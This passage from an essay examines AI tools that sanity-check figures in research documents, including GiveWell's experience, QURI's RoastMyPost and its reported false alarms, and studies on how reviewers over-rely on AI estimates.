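A narrower use seems to have worked better. GiveWell says on its blog that an AI model with human oversight catches errors in its cost-effectiveness calculations that previously took tedious review to find. It says it has had more limited success using AI for open-ended criticism. The blog gives no counts, but its account fits the tests on research papers, where models found far more wrong numbers when the prompt told them to look for such errors.

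An outside reply, *GiveWell's AI red-teaming limitations aren't a model problem*, attributes the low share of useful criticisms to asking one model to do everything in a single pass, and proposes a six-stage pipeline instead. This explanation is plausible, since a separate stage could discard criticisms with invented evidence, but confirming it would require running both set-ups on the same reports and having the same judges rate the results.

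*Announcing RoastMyPost* (Gooen, 2025) describes a more direct example of a sanity-checking tool, a QURI website that runs separate checks on blog posts and research documents. Its Math Check passes simple calculations to a program and the rest to a model. Its Forecast Check finds percentage forecasts, compares them with a model's own probabilities and flags large differences. Its Fact Check searches the web. Gooen calls the rate of false alarms "significant" without giving a figure, and recommends the tool for pointing out possible problems to a person, not for public verdicts.

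Users have reported false alarms. One author received a Fact Check result stating that there are more farmed chickens than farmed shrimps, apparently because the check had confused the number of animals killed with the number alive at any one time. A user quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *Announcing RoastMyPost* reported that another check had flagged GPT-5 and Grok 4 as nonexistent, presumably because they were newer than its training data.

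The author with the shrimp example had a stronger objection, which was that almost none of the flags they opened called for an edit, although the tool had confirmed most of the true claims in the post. Confirming true claims is little use if the tool finds no false ones, because the author already believed the true ones. Other users found the tool helpful for drafts, and one philosophical writer valued its mistaken criticisms because they showed how readers might misunderstand a post.

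### Ways of presenting a check

A tool can present the same finding in several ways. The table shows five, using the mistaken safe limit in the black plastic study as the example.

| Form | What the reviewer would see | Evidence from trials |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "The limit of 42,000 is probably wrong" | No significant overall gain on hard cases (Jain and colleagues) |
| Explanation | "The limit looks too low for an adult's body weight" | People accept more wrong answers (Irons and colleagues); helps when right and harms when wrong (Jain and colleagues) |
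| Source passage | The regulator's sentence giving the dose per kilogram | People catch more errors than with explanations (Irons and colleagues); helps new raters but not practised ones (Jain and colleagues) |
| Familiar comparison | "The limit for 60 kilograms is only six times the limit for one" | Readers notice more altered figures (Barrio and colleagues) |
| Recomputation | "7,000 × 60 = 420,000" | None of these trials tested it separately |

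Recomputation should help people catch errors, because a reviewer can confirm a multiplication in seconds. Worledge and colleagues suggest looking for tasks where people can verify an answer faster than they can produce one, and arithmetic fits that description. But a correct calculation can support a false alarm, as when GPT-4.1 correctly added up an incomplete list of Cisco's assets. A reviewer who checked only the addition would have accepted the false alarm. The reviewer might notice the missing items if shown the passage each input came from and the rule that connects the inputs.

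Reviewers also need evidence in a form they can use. In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, Hugie, Irger and colleagues (2026) watched ten biologists use Anthropic's Claude Science to analyse their own images of tissue. The agent produced 75 charts and pictures, none interactive, and four of the ten biologists opened their data in a separate image viewer to check it. One waited 24 minutes for a working view. People with less at stake might have accepted the charts. For a document full of numbers, the equivalent of the image viewer is a link that opens the right page or spreadsheet cell.

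Reviewers may also rely less on a model's wrong answer if they form their own first. Jain and colleagues cite experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which this kind of forced thinking reduced over-reliance, though Hugie and colleagues note that participants liked the most effective designs least. For a sanity check, the reviewer could write down a rough figure before looking at the model's estimate.

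That precaution won't catch an error that the reviewer and the model share. In a study by Rosbach and colleagues, which Hugie and colleagues describe, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI's estimate in view. The experts gave inaccurate AI estimates more weight when the estimates agreed with their own initial mistakes. If a reviewer and a model both confuse cement with concrete, the model's check will reassure the reviewer, and both will reject the correct figure.
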